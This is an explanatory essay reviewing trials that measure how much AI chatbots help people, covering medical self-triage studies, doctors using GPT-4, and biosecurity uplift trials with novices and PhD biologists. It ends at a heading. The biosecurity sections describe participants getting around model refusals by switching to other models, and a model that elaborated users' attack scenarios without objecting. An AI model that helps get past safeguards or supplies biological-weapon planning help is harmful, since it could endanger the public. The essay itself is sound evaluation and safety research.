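When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, two seemed to have judged the chatbot as they would a person. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor guide if a chatbot sounds just as sure when it is wrong. People in the GPT-4o group were also more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions. Users who cannot tell they have had bad advice have little reason to change how they use the tool.

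Some people may pass over a chatbot's suggestions because they prefer to judge for themselves. In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people said that they used symptom checkers and chatbots to gather and analyse information but put it together and made the final decision themselves. This is reasonable with a tool that is often wrong, and it sometimes worked. One Oxford participant with the kidney stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, steered the conversation back and reached a correct answer. Another deliberately held back a detail and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions.

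An older experiment with radiologists, which Bean and colleagues cite, suggests that much can be lost when people use an AI's answer, even when no information is lost in describing the case to it. Radiologists with AI help were no better at reading chest X-rays than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. The AI read the images directly, so nobody could have left out a symptom. The radiologists must have lost the benefit of the AI when they decided how to use its answers.

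### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted their results.

The first was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions from their scenarios and gave them to the three models after five solved examples. The models typically reached the pass mark of about 60%. For every combination of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. In several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' scores, so they did not predict which scenarios users would struggle with.

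The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap because the scores for single scenarios were noisy. The tinnitus scenario had only six exam questions, and the bleed around the brain had ten. Noise can hide a real correlation, but it is unlikely to produce a gap in the same direction 30 times out of 30.

The second test replaced the participants with another copy of GPT-4o. The researchers told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It then consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the two trial questions. They ran this ten times for each combination of scenario and chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

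The simulated patients did considerably better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. They were also far too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas real participants given the same scenario made different choices. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real participants did only about 2 to 3 points better at choosing the level of care and no better at naming conditions.

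Simulated patients named a relevant condition almost as often as the chatbots had mentioned one to real users. The simulation may have gone wrong because these patients left out symptoms about as often as people do but accepted the chatbot's suggestions too readily, or because GPT-4o used its own medical knowledge regardless of its instructions. Either way, a developer who relied on this kind of simulation would overestimate how well the public does with a chatbot. That error would make a medical product look safer than it is, and would make a model tested with simulated biology novices look more dangerous.

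### Could the trial itself explain the gap?

The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act as patients, and they may not have tried as hard as someone who was really ill. They also could not look at a rash or press on a sore spot to answer a chatbot's question. But they had a clear written description of their symptoms, which real patients do not have. The control group was acting too, so a lack of effort cannot easily explain why people with chatbots did worse than people without them, though it could explain some of the difference between the users and the models alone.

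The choice of scenarios may have favoured the control group. The doctors based them on common conditions from the UK's national clinical guidelines and chose ones whose symptoms they could describe without specialist terms. A public health website is likely to explain such conditions well. Bean and colleagues accept that the results might differ for rare diseases or unusual symptoms, where a search engine may be less helpful.

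The scoring probably introduced little error. A program compared answers with the doctors' list, allowing for misspellings and small differences in wording. When the researchers checked 200 cases by hand, they found that it had wrongly accepted two answers and wrongly rejected two. They also had to replace 98 participants whose chatbots failed to respond because of technical faults, but the people who dropped out partway through were spread fairly evenly across the groups.

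A fixed answer format may have made the models look worse at choosing the level of care than they were. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five newer models on 17 scenarios. It was a response to a different study, which found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of about half of emergencies. That study required the model to answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

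In a case of severe asthma, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across all the scenarios, the models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam-style test and 70.1% of the time when they could reply freely to messages like those a patient might type.

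The overall improvement was modest, and two of the tested models also did the marking. But the models in the Oxford trial also had to pick from a fixed list, so their 56.3% may understate the quality of the advice they would have given in free text. If so, the realized share for level of care, at most about 79% on the reported figures, is too high. The letter-only scores in ChatBench had the same effect.

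### Newer models

All three chatbots in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and current models are much better. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what newer models could achieve, but they doubt that higher scores on medical tests will help real users. Their doubt is reasonable for naming conditions, because the old models already named them correctly in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, and more medical knowledge could hardly raise that score. Most of the improvement would have to come from better conversations, in which the model asks about missing symptoms and makes clear which of its suggestions matters most.

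There is more room for improvement in choosing the right level of care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models alone chose the right level in 57.8 to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3 to 62.4%. These ranges overlap, so some of the models would have been little help to a well-informed user. A model that was nearly always right could help more, if people followed its advice.

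The Google experiment gives some reason for optimism about conversations, but it did not measure users' final decisions. A large trial in China measured those decisions. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, each of the 6,360 participants read one of 48 short scenarios and guessed the diagnosis and the care needed, then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 experienced doctors on the same scenarios, so they should be able to calculate both uplift and realized share.

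That trial finished in July 2025, but its registry entry gives no results. According to the entry, the researchers excluded people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but people in the search group only if they finished in under three. Using a chatbot may simply take longer, but the different cutoffs could also bias the comparison in the chatbot's favor by removing more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group.

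### Doctors with and without training

Researchers at Penn State found that chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy, and suggested that the tools may work best when trained physicians use them. A doctor knows which symptoms to mention and can often recognise a bad answer, so both kinds of loss should be smaller, but the first major trial did not support this.

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors complex written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' realized share was therefore about 83%, far above that of the Oxford participants, but nearly all of it came from what they could already do.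 The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because in this one experts marked the doctors' reasoning in detail instead of looking for one correct condition.

All 22 doctors whose transcripts are available had used the model. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions they disagreed with. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test these explanations. It also notes that the result does not rule out a modest benefit of up to 8 points. The advantage of GPT-4 alone over doctors without it could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

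Doctors did benefit from GPT-4 when answering questions about how to manage patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions of this kind, many with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored at least six points higher on average than those without it. Perhaps doctors are more willing to add a model's suggestions to a treatment plan than to give up a diagnosis they have already made, though this is a guess.

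A team at LUMS, a university in Lahore, gave 58 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes, and then tested their diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who used GPT-4o averaged 71%, compared with 43% for those who used conventional online resources. This 28-point difference is far larger than the 2 points in the American trial. The training may explain why, but the trial can't confirm this because both groups were trained.

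The trial cannot show that, however, because both groups received the training. It measured how much GPT-4o helps doctors who have been trained to use it. The model was also newer than the one in the American trial, and the doctors without it scored much lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give every doctor the model and train only half of them.

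*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* has a similar weakness. Doctors from many countries took a test, attended a short online course on AI, then scored higher on a similar test. But they could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the improvement might have come from the model, the course or practice. The participants were also volunteers who finished both tests, and were probably keener on AI than most doctors.

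People can gain a lot from a language model when they have a lot of room to improve. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did. Nearly all the students had used language models before.

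The Oxford participants had plenty of room to improve and did not benefit, so room to improve cannot be the whole explanation. The students and the Pakistani doctors knew enough medicine to describe a case properly and recognise a plausible diagnosis, even if they could not have thought of it themselves. A chatbot may help such people most. The American doctors also knew enough, but they already scored 74% without help and may have had less reason to change their minds.

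Doctors can also rely on a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with help from a model. The invitation did not warn them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. Encouraging doctors to defer to GPT-4 might well have raised their scores in the American trial, where it scored much higher than they did. But the same advice would hurt their accuracy when the model is wrong and they would have been right, which is presumably why the course in Pakistan spent time on spotting the model's mistakes.

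## Novices and experts on biology problems at a computer

Someone who has never studied biology usually cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong about it, whereas a doctor sometimes can. AI companies are thinking of such novices when they ask whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer. They also scored models working alone on most of the same tests, so their study measures both uplift and realized share.

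### How the study worked

The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between having access to AI models and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with and without models. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. Most of them did one long task, and the researchers assigned each person at random to work with or without models.

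People in the assisted condition could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. People in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

The study used eight sets of problems. Most questions had a 90-minute limit, but the longest task took up to 13 hours. Every half hour, participants wrote down their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. On most tests, scores rose over time for people with models but barely changed for people without them, so a shorter study would probably have found less uplift.

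On several tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, with no credit for a partly correct answer, so guessing rarely works. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

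### What "4.16 times" means

Zhang and colleagues sum up their results by saying that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. That number is actually an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

*odds ratio = (assisted accuracy ÷ assisted error rate) ÷ (unassisted accuracy ÷ unassisted error rate)*

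After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, an uplift of about 12 percentage points. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. The 4.16 figure is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer, which rose from 5/95 (about 0.053) to 17/83 (about 0.205). That is roughly a fourfold increase, and rounding explains the difference from 4.16.

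The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 2.63 to 6.87. For someone who starts at 5%, that corresponds to an assisted accuracy of 12% to 27%, and even the low end would be a large improvement.

The adjusted figures are lower than the raw scores on most of the individual tests. This is probably because they come from a statistical model that estimates how a typical participant would do on a typical question, and such estimates tend to be lower than a plain average when most answers are wrong.

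### Realized share on four tests

Novices gained a lot from the models, but on some tests the models would have done much better without them.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Realized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 51% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | 70% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 100% |
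| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 132% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model) | 260% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the realized share is twice as high when measured against the average model as against the best one. Neither comparison is quite fair. Participants did not know in advance which model would do best on a test, and the researchers could identify it only afterwards, when its top score may have been partly luck. The average includes weak models that a sensible user might have abandoned. The 100% for human pathogens would presumably be lower against the best model.

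The models' 24-point lead in molecular biology is unlikely to be due to chance. About two people in each condition answered each of the 40 questions, giving roughly 80 assisted answers. But the same ten people gave all of those assisted answers, and a different ten might have used the models better.

The result on Humanity's Last Exam is much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues used only 18 of its questions, with one person per question. A score of 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers, and the best model's 21.1% to just under four. Some participants found exam questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early. A single correct answer found that way would account for most of the lead over the model.

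The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems, which may be true, but their own summary lists the exam questions as single-choice. A simpler explanation is that participants had several models, a research tool and up to four hours per question, while the standalone score came from putting each question to a model without any solved examples. A realized share above 100% would then be another case of testers not drawing out everything the models could do.

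### Why novices did worse than the models

To find out how people had used the models, the researchers had an AI model label the notes participants wrote after each task. Participants had asked a model directly for the answer in 80.5% of assisted cases, tried to check what a model told them in 83.1%, and were unsure which model to believe in 51.9%. The paper presents these as shares of participants, but the percentages fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of people in the study, so the researchers probably counted a person once for each test.

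Zhang and colleagues think under-reliance may be part of the explanation, meaning that people trusted their own judgement too much when the model was more likely to be right. Anyone who had copied the best model's answers in molecular biology would have scored about 49% instead of 25%. The researchers also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who checks an answer but misunderstands the source may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

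That last finding does not prove that deferring would help. On an easy question, all the models give the same answer, so people are more likely to accept it and more likely to be right. To test whether deferring helps, researchers would have to tell a random group of participants to accept the model's answer.

Copying a model's answer can also mean missing its errors. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question and looked elsewhere to settle it, which a person who simply trusted Claude would not have done. The researchers suspect that catching serious errors contributed more to the uplift than explanations or information gathering did, because they estimate that having models raised the rate of such corrections by 37 percentage points. But the interval around that estimate runs from 6 to 67 points, and the raw difference was small, with serious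 corrections in 17% of assisted cases and 10% of the others.

Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%, so the models made people's confidence somewhat more accurate. In the Oxford medical trial, people could barely tell a chatbot's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. The biology novices had more time and more models to compare, which may be why they did better.

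### Weak points of the study

Access to models made no significant difference on one of the eight sets, a long design task in virology. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, so participants had to understand one document instead of searching for the right literature. That probably removed much of what the models could have contributed. The result also suggests that a novice with a technical background can get quite far without AI once they have the right source.

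The scores on this task are also less reliable than the others because the instructions for human participants left out a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the task's last part. The researchers marked people on the remaining seven. The models did not receive the paper and were marked on all ten.

Assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the human pathogens test, for example, they scored 41.3% against the experts' 31.0%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, and might have closed the gap with another hour. In molecular biology, they beat the assisted novices even with less time, by 32.5% to 25.3%. An attacker would not face a 30-minute limit, so the novices' absolute scores matter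 more for judging risk than whether they beat the experts.

These novices were not entirely typical. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which would tend to raise their realized share, and at least one person in the control condition mentioned past laboratory work. Only the programmers were randomly assigned. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between conditions in a fixed order. Alternating controls for differences between people, but someone who learned about viruses from a model could use that knowledge later when working without one, which would make the uplift look smaller than it was.

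### Did the safeguards get in the way?

The study's most alarming finding is that 89.6% of participants showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. Scale AI's summary describes these participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers".

The figure counts people whose notes did not mention a problem. The questions after each task covered unhelpful or frustrating moments with the models, but not refusals. Someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might never have written it down. A separate label for refusals is even harder to interpret, because it appeared in 24.7% of assisted cases and in 22.1% of control cases, which involved no models.

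When the researchers gave the long virology task to four models on their own, two refused most or all of it. A person with several models could turn to one of the others, so the results may better reflect what a determined user with a choice of models can do than how well any one company's safeguards work. Many of the test questions resemble ordinary laboratory problems, which a safeguard should arguably let through.

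Companies have changed their safeguards since then. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design now go to Opus 5, a less capable model than Fable. A novice who repeated the study today with only the public version of Fable would probably get less than its full ability, even if it never refused a request.

### Early trials with written plans

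Answering hard questions is only part of what a person would need to do to cause harm. In planning trials, participants write a full plan or laboratory protocol, and experts mark it.

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind with GPT-4, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had studied some biology. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the trial did not settle whether GPT-4 helped. But on both measures the experts gained at least twice as much as the students, the opposite of what one would expect if a model mainly supplied missing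 knowledge.

In the same year, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They asked 36 people of varying expertise to plan an attack, some with one of two language models and some with only the internet. Scores were slightly higher with one model and slightly lower with the other, but neither difference was significant. Participants complained that the models kept refusing, whereas OpenAI had given its experts a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because today's models are far more capable.

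### Anthropic's trials with novices

Anthropic began to find larger effects in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, describes the design of Anthropic's trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of steps. Anthropic was the only company in the comparison credited with such a trial.

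According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to treat Claude Opus 4 more cautiously. Anthropic released the model with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help those safeguards are meant to prevent. With groups this small, one or two unusually good participants could change the average a lot. Anthropic had reported in early 2025 that even the best plan from an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

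### Trials with PhD biologists

Anthropic has since concentrated on people with more training. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in biological weapons or defence, spent up to 16 hours writing a protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

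| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, earning about 64% of the marks compared with 37%. But they averaged well above 1.8 critical failures, the threshold below which Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but this may mean little, because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

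If avoiding a critical failure counts as a point, the biologists with Mythos Preview scored 13.7 out of 18 and the model alone scored 14. Their realized share was therefore about 98%, compared with 51% for novices in molecular biology. The biologists' training may not explain this difference, because the two studies used different models and tasks. The biologists may also have matched the model partly by copying most of what it wrote.

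The best result matters more for risk than the averages do. The best biologist's protocol had two critical failures, while the model's five attempts on its own had three to five each. At least one person therefore added something that the model did not manage alone, and the model's average score was a poor guide to the best result a trained user could get from it.

Anthropic also asked ten PhD-level biologists to use Mythos Preview to develop a scenario for a catastrophic biological attack. Outside graders judged that no plan both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. In several cases, the participant had proposed an unworkable idea and the model had elaborated on it without objecting. But people with deep expertise in the field could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios, and a model that builds on whatever its user suggests will be more useful to people who make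 good suggestions.

Even with a perfect protocol, a novice would still have to do the practical work. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI gave no significant advantage on the most demanding measure.

### Can a model replace a specialist?

The clearest evidence that models can make up for missing expertise comes from a harmless task. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models. The teams had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two leading experts on this one, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility.

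Anthropic treated this as the strongest single sign that the model might be nearing the company's higher danger threshold, at which a model could replace scarce world-class experts. But with so few teams, the result could easily be luck. If all six teams had been equally good, two generalist teams would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model contributed. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team attempted it without AI to test that estimate.

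A repeat of the exercise in September had a slightly different result. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that two specialist teams marginally outscored three generalist teams, though graders could not reliably tell which were which. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had not mentioned, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes. Together, the two exercises suggest that a model can bring a trained biologist close to a specialist on a planning task. They provide much less evidence about people with no biology training, because even the generalists had doctorates and worked with an expert in language models.

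Specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this impression might be misleading, since people find it harder to spot mistakes outside their own field. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 seem to support the warning. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. When the company's own science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model, they had to draw on their own expertise to ask useful questions, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

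Similar differences appeared in chemistry. Seven PhD chemists who used Mythos 5 did significantly better than three who had only the internet, and Anthropic observed that people benefited more from the model if they had more expertise and were better at eliciting its abilities. Experts can still disagree about the same model. Two chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero, meaning that it was no more helpful than a textbook or a simple web search.

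Anthropic partly relied on such differences when it decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold. In its experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of revision, and performance drops quickly when the user guides it badly. This argument is reasonable for careless users, but a well-funded group could hire a biologist and someone skilled with language models, as Anthropic did. Whether policy should focus on such groups or on novices is a separate question.

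Anthropic's tests of models alone may not be a safe upper limit either. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on LessWrong, estimates that in a task where models and people designed RNA sequences, the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If so, the model's standalone score was probably too low, and an expert with a larger computing budget might get more out of it than Anthropic's testers did.

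## Novices with AI in a real laboratory

According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this question, which they ran at the nonprofit Active Site.

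### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates. About half came from biological fields, so many of them knew some biology even though they were new to laboratory work.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters switched off. GPT-5 came out partway through, and the researchers added it for the last few weeks.

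Participants had five tasks. They started by measuring very small volumes of liquid, then tried to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks, because anyone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need to do all three.

Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and let people do each task separately instead of building on their own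 earlier results.

Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups. Four people in the internet group later said they had occasionally used AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion. The trial can measure uplift but not a realized share, because a chatbot cannot do laboratory work by itself and so has no standalone score to compare with.

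### Results from start to finish

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
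| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Participants with AI did 1.4 percentage points worse on the main measure than those without it, a difference that one or two lucky participants could have reversed. The 95% confidence interval runs from nearly 10 points worse with AI to nearly 7 points better.

Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large benefit, but it provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

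The people who finished were probably unusual. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, only about four people across both groups would have managed both, but at least nine did. Some of this is because people who dropped out failed at everything, but it also suggests that a few able participants did well across tasks. An average over all 77 people in the AI group is a poor guide to what the best of them could do with a better model.

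### Signs of help along the way

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance on a test that looked only for improvement. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, with 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeding. Excluding dropouts probably did not distort the comparison much, since 13 people dropped out of the AI group and 12 out of the internet group. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the added risk of false positives, so the evidence is only suggestive. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and typically in three attempts instead of four.

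Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in AI's effect between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason to trust it less than the main one. Even the upper end of the credible interval is below the 3.5-fold gain in accuracy that novices in Zhang and colleagues' study made on biology problems at a computer.

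The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the right ones. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the steps, all but the final step of assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts as completing the earlier ones. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

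The lead in virus production is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers had supplied too little DNA for participants to reach the original pass mark, so they cut it to a fifth after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group. On an intermediate measure for the same task, the two groups were level at 13%.

### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The 77 were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

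Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But they expected AI to raise success by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double success, and the virologists were closer to the actual relative effect. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be partly noise.

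Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked in the same survey to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. This suggests they considered the trial relevant to the risk but far from decisive.

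### Skill that text cannot convey

An obvious explanation for the disappointing result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist can tell by looking that cells are unhealthy, and keeps a sample sterile without thinking about each movement. A chatbot can describe these skills, but a description may not be enough for someone who has never used them.

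The exit survey fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show how to hold a pipette in a way that text cannot. However, the AI group had models from three companies, so its votes for AI may have been divided among them. That group also used the models more than any single website.

Tests of models on their own support the same conclusion. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of written tasks based on real laboratory protocols, models did comparatively well at working out what experimental evidence supports, but worse when a task depended on tacit knowledge or on an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach. Since the tasks required no manual skill, some tacit knowledge must be judgement, and a better model might be able to pass more of it on.

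The results across tasks are harder to explain by a lack of manual skill. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, skills that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half the internet group managed it, and it was the task where AI seemed to help most. People with AI also typically needed five attempts to learn to measure small volumes accurately, compared with eight for those without. AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA, which involves much more desk work. If manual skill had been the main obstacle, one would expect AI to help more with assembling DNA than with growing cells. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so this comparison is not conclusive, but it is a good reason to look at what happened before people began the physical work.

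### Users who did not draw out what the models knew

Participants may not have gotten the models' best advice. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a culture dish or an unfamiliar machine might have helped a model find the problem. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. METR says more data is needed to know whether uploading images helps.

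People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models and others used well over a million tokens. Heavy users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were people who uploaded more images. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants needed more skill at prompting than a four-hour lesson gave them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers could check the link between chatbot use and success only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For that task, the data are consistent with a moderate increase in use doubling the odds of success or making no difference. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of success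 at growing cells, so general ability may have mattered more than how often people consulted a chatbot.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the tasks probably don't explain the difference. GPT-4o users in the Oxford medical trial thought well of chatbots despite doing badly with them, but they never found out whether their answers were right. People in a laboratory soon learn from dead cells or a failed DNA test that something has gone wrong, though they can't always tell what.

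### Models that gave wrong advice

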